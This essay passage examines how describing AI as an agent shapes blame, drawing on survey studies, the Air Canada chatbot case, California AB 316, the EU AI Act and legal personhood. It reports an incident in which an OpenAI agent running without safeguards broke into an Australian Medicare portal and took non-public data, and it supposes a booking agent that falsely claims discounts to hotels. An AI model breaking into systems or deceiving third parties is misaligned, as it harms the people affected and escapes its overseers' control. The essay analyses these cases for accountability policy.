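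This doesn't show that seeing the system as human-like caused people to hold it responsible. So in the second study the researchers gave some participants a story in which a human artist used the AI as a tool, and others a story in which the AI was an artist that acted independently. The table shows the differences in judgement between the two groups, in standard deviations. The calculation uses the paper's test statistics, which imply about 320 participants, and assumes the groups were the same size.

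| Who | Responsibility in the agent version | Share of $400,000 in awards or fines |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Higher by 0.29 | Not asked |
| Artist, who used the AI | Lower by 0.38 | Lower by 0.60 |
| Technologist, who created the learning algorithm | Higher by 0.35 | Higher by 0.49 |
| Curator, who chose the picture and took it to auction | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Crowd, whose work the algorithm learned from | No clear difference | No clear difference |

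These effects are modest. If we pick one reader of each version at random, the reader of the tool version will hold the artist more responsible about 60 per cent of the time. If the wording made no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent. Readers of both versions held the artist most responsible, followed by the curator, the technologist and the crowd.

The result doesn't fit Watson's worry very well, because calling the AI an agent shifted responsibility from the person using the system towards the person who had created the method behind it, rather than excusing everyone. This happened for fines as well as awards. If it carried over to the Lisbon booking, calling the AI an agent would make the woman seem less responsible and the company more so.

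But this result may not apply to today's language models. The first study described the artist as taking the inputs and the learning algorithm and producing a trained algorithm. With language models, the developer does that, not the person typing a request. The artist who was blamed less was therefore doing part of what OpenAI does as well as part of what its customers do.

### What survey stories can show

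Because readers were randomly assigned a story, the difference in their answers must come from the stories. But the agent version both used human-like language and described the AI as doing more by itself, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who learns that the AI acted independently may sensibly conclude that the artist did less. That would be a response to new information rather than a bias caused by a word. A better test would list exactly the same steps in both versions and change only the words used to refer to the AI.

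The participants were also paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, and they judged a few paragraphs about art. A jury would hear both sides for days and have to agree on a verdict that costs someone money. The researchers themselves say that people's opinions about blame don't settle who deserves it.

Research on driving further supports the first worry. In a study by Tripat Gill that Epstein and colleagues describe, people thought it more permissible for a self-driving car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to, because they held the car responsible. Again, this could be partly reasonable, because a passenger controls much less than a driver does.

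The best evidence on the second worry is *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, a 2024 experiment with 1,802 people, run in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged people who had used an ordinary language model, a model further trained on the user's own earlier writing, or no AI. They generally gave users more credit for a good result if the model had learned from the user's own work. For a harmful result, the type of model made no significant difference to the blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed users more for relying on any language model than for using none. The experiment varied the technology rather than the wording, so it can't show whether calling the model an agent would have made people more lenient.

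None of these experiments measured support for regulation, and guessing it from the results on blame would be a mistake. People who think of AI as a dangerous agent may want strict rules for the companies that release it, but so may people who think of it as a tool, just as people want strict rules for carmakers.

Journalists have to choose their words before better experiments are available. In 2026 the Associated Press, whose style rules many newsrooms follow, adopted a rule against human-like language for AI. Such a rule covers only one of the two things that Epstein and colleagues varied. A reporter can avoid writing that a system "wanted" a password and still write that "an AI agent broke into a government website", which leaves out the company. "OpenAI's agent broke into a government website" also avoids human-like language, but it names the company.

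### Courts and legislatures

Judges and legislators have mostly refused to let companies blame the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't give refunds after travel, as stated on another page of its website.

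Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

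The argument was odd because calling the chatbot an agent in the legal sense would have strengthened the case against Air Canada. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for somebody else, and a company is normally bound by what its agents say within that authority. If a human employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer, the airline would probably have lost too. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only answered questions, which Moffatt used weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

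Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the Lisbon booking led to a lawsuit there, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had invented the student discount without being told to.

AB 316 still allows other defences. The company could argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the woman was partly at fault. Like the company, she couldn't blame the AI, because the law covers users as well as developers.

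Because AI systems often surprise their makers, the most important defence may be that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not every step that led to it. A booking company that rewards its agent for low prices and doesn't check what the agent tells hotels can predict that the agent will falsely claim some discounts, even if it can't predict which ones.

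Treating something as an agent in the basic sense does not have to excuse the person in charge of it. When a dog bites a postman, California law makes the owner pay even if the dog has never bitten anyone before.

The European Union's AI Act describes AI in agent-like terms without making it a legal agent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy", which the act's introductory text explains as some independence from human involvement. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but does not have to, so a model whose weights stay fixed after training still counts. The system must also infer, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions that can affect its surroundings.

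The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is close to some of the behavioural tests for agency, but it only determines which systems the act covers. The duties fall on people and companies, chiefly the "provider" that develops a system or has it developed, and the "deployer" that uses it professionally. The definition also mentions objectives without saying whose they are. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whether an AI system has purposes of its own before fining the company that made it.

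### Legal persons and moral agents

Harari called AI an agent in his Davos speech, and asked every leader in the audience to decide whether their country will recognise AI systems as legal persons. He explained that a legal person is an entity the law gives certain rights and duties, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies are legal persons in many countries, and so are rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India.

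Harari argues that legal personhood for companies, rivers and gods has so far been a legal fiction, because humans make the decisions for them. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he thinks AI systems will soon be able to run a bank account or a corporation without human executives or trustees. He also warns that a country may not be able to avoid the effects by refusing to recognise AI systems as legal persons. If the United States recognised millions of AI persons and they started companies, other countries would have to choose between letting those companies in and cutting themselves off from part of the American economy.

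His examples show that a legal person doesn't have to be able to make decisions, since a river can be one. Nor does it have to be a moral agent, one that can deserve praise or blame. A newborn baby can inherit a house but can't be blamed for what it does. Enslaved people in the American South were moral agents, and courts punished them for crimes, but the law treated them as property and mostly barred them from owning property themselves. So an AI system could become a legal person even if Keshet is right that it can't be morally responsible.

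*Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper by researchers at Imperial College London and Stanford, argues that an AI system "is understandable as an agent but not as a person" and so has neither a will nor rights. The claim about rights is a fair description of the law, but something can have a will without being a person, as a cat does. The paper's more useful warning is that an AI system may control people on behalf of others who stay hidden.

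Legal personhood could make this easier. Suppose the Lisbon booking agent were a legal person with 50 euros in its account. The hotel could sue it and win but recover at most 50 of its 200 euros, while the company that built the agent and took the profits might owe nothing. Limited liability already protects shareholders in a similar way, but a company has directors whom a court can question and sometimes punish. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Many experts objected, partly because this would let manufacturers avoid liability, and the AI Act does not give AI systems legal personhood.

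Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also excludes animals and "environmental elements", and Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes bodies of water and plants. These laws are aimed as much at the kind of legal personhood New Zealand has given a river as at AI. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, covers only AI and would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and stop them from owning property, running companies or marrying.

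The declaration about sentience is the weakest part of the Ohio bill, because a legislature can't settle a factual question by voting on it. The bill doesn't need the declaration either, since Ohio could grant or deny machines legal personhood whether or not they are sentient. It already denies personhood to dogs and grants it to companies.

Banning legal personhood for AI closes off one way of avoiding blame, but it doesn't determine which human should be liable, and it may not stop AI from running a business. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued for years that under existing American law a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's output, and then leave. The program would then make decisions for a company that is itself a legal person. Rules about who may run a company address this more directly. Australia, for example, requires company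 directors to be human adults, and at least one director of a private company must live in the country.

### The Medicare data portal

Australia also had to assign responsibility for something an AI agent had already done. Early on 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending, as instructed. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it retrieved both public and non-public data.

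OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government at 2.42 am on 10 September, by emailing a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. The agency's staff saw the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

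OpenAI wrote that "an OpenAI model identified a way to make the server carry out instructions." The Australian government used stronger language, with Prime Minister Anthony Albanese telling reporters that an AI agent had "infiltrated an Australian Government website" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The government later called it "a rogue AI agent" in a press release.

Ministers who used agent language still criticised OpenAI, which suggests that such language doesn't excuse companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the same press release called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, instead compared AI to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government drew the same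 conclusion from both metaphors. However, one case can't show how the words affected public opinion, and a foreign company that waits weeks to report a break-in would probably have annoyed ministers however they described its software.

The government could criticise the delay without taking a view on what AI is, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for about a month and then chose a poor way to report it. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate.

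The review also faulted the government, whose procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise something like this. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one faulty portal. A better understanding of AI agents would have helped, because a break-in with no criminal or foreign spy behind it can look like a minor technical fault, especially when no personal information seems to have been taken.

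Responsibility for the break-in is harder to assign than responsibility for the delay, because nobody had told the agent to break into anything. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was that officials consider creating a criminal offence for a company that develops an AI model which "engages in harmful conduct", if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose employees or other associates bribe foreign officials. In both, the company is guilty of not preventing a harmful act by someone or something else.

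This wording treats the model as something that acts but still holds the company responsible. It also makes evidence about how AI agents behave relevant in court, because the steps that count as reasonable depend on what the system is likely to do. A warning in the instructions might be enough for software that stops at an obstacle, but not for a system that fails to get into one health agency and tries another. The more developers know about this tendency, the harder it is for them to argue that they didn't expect a break-in.

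For now the offence is an idea for departments to explore, and OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the breach. The government expects to introduce the planned laws in 2027, along with a new regulator. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken those laws. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work.

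The Medicare case was also unusually simple, because OpenAI had built the agent, removed the safeguards and given it the task. If a small consulting firm had bought the same agent and asked it the same question about medical spending, the firm would have been the user and would have known far less than OpenAI about what the agent might do. The proposed offence would still apply to the developer, but it wouldn't apply to a customer who deliberately switched off the safeguards, unless the customer also counted as a developer.
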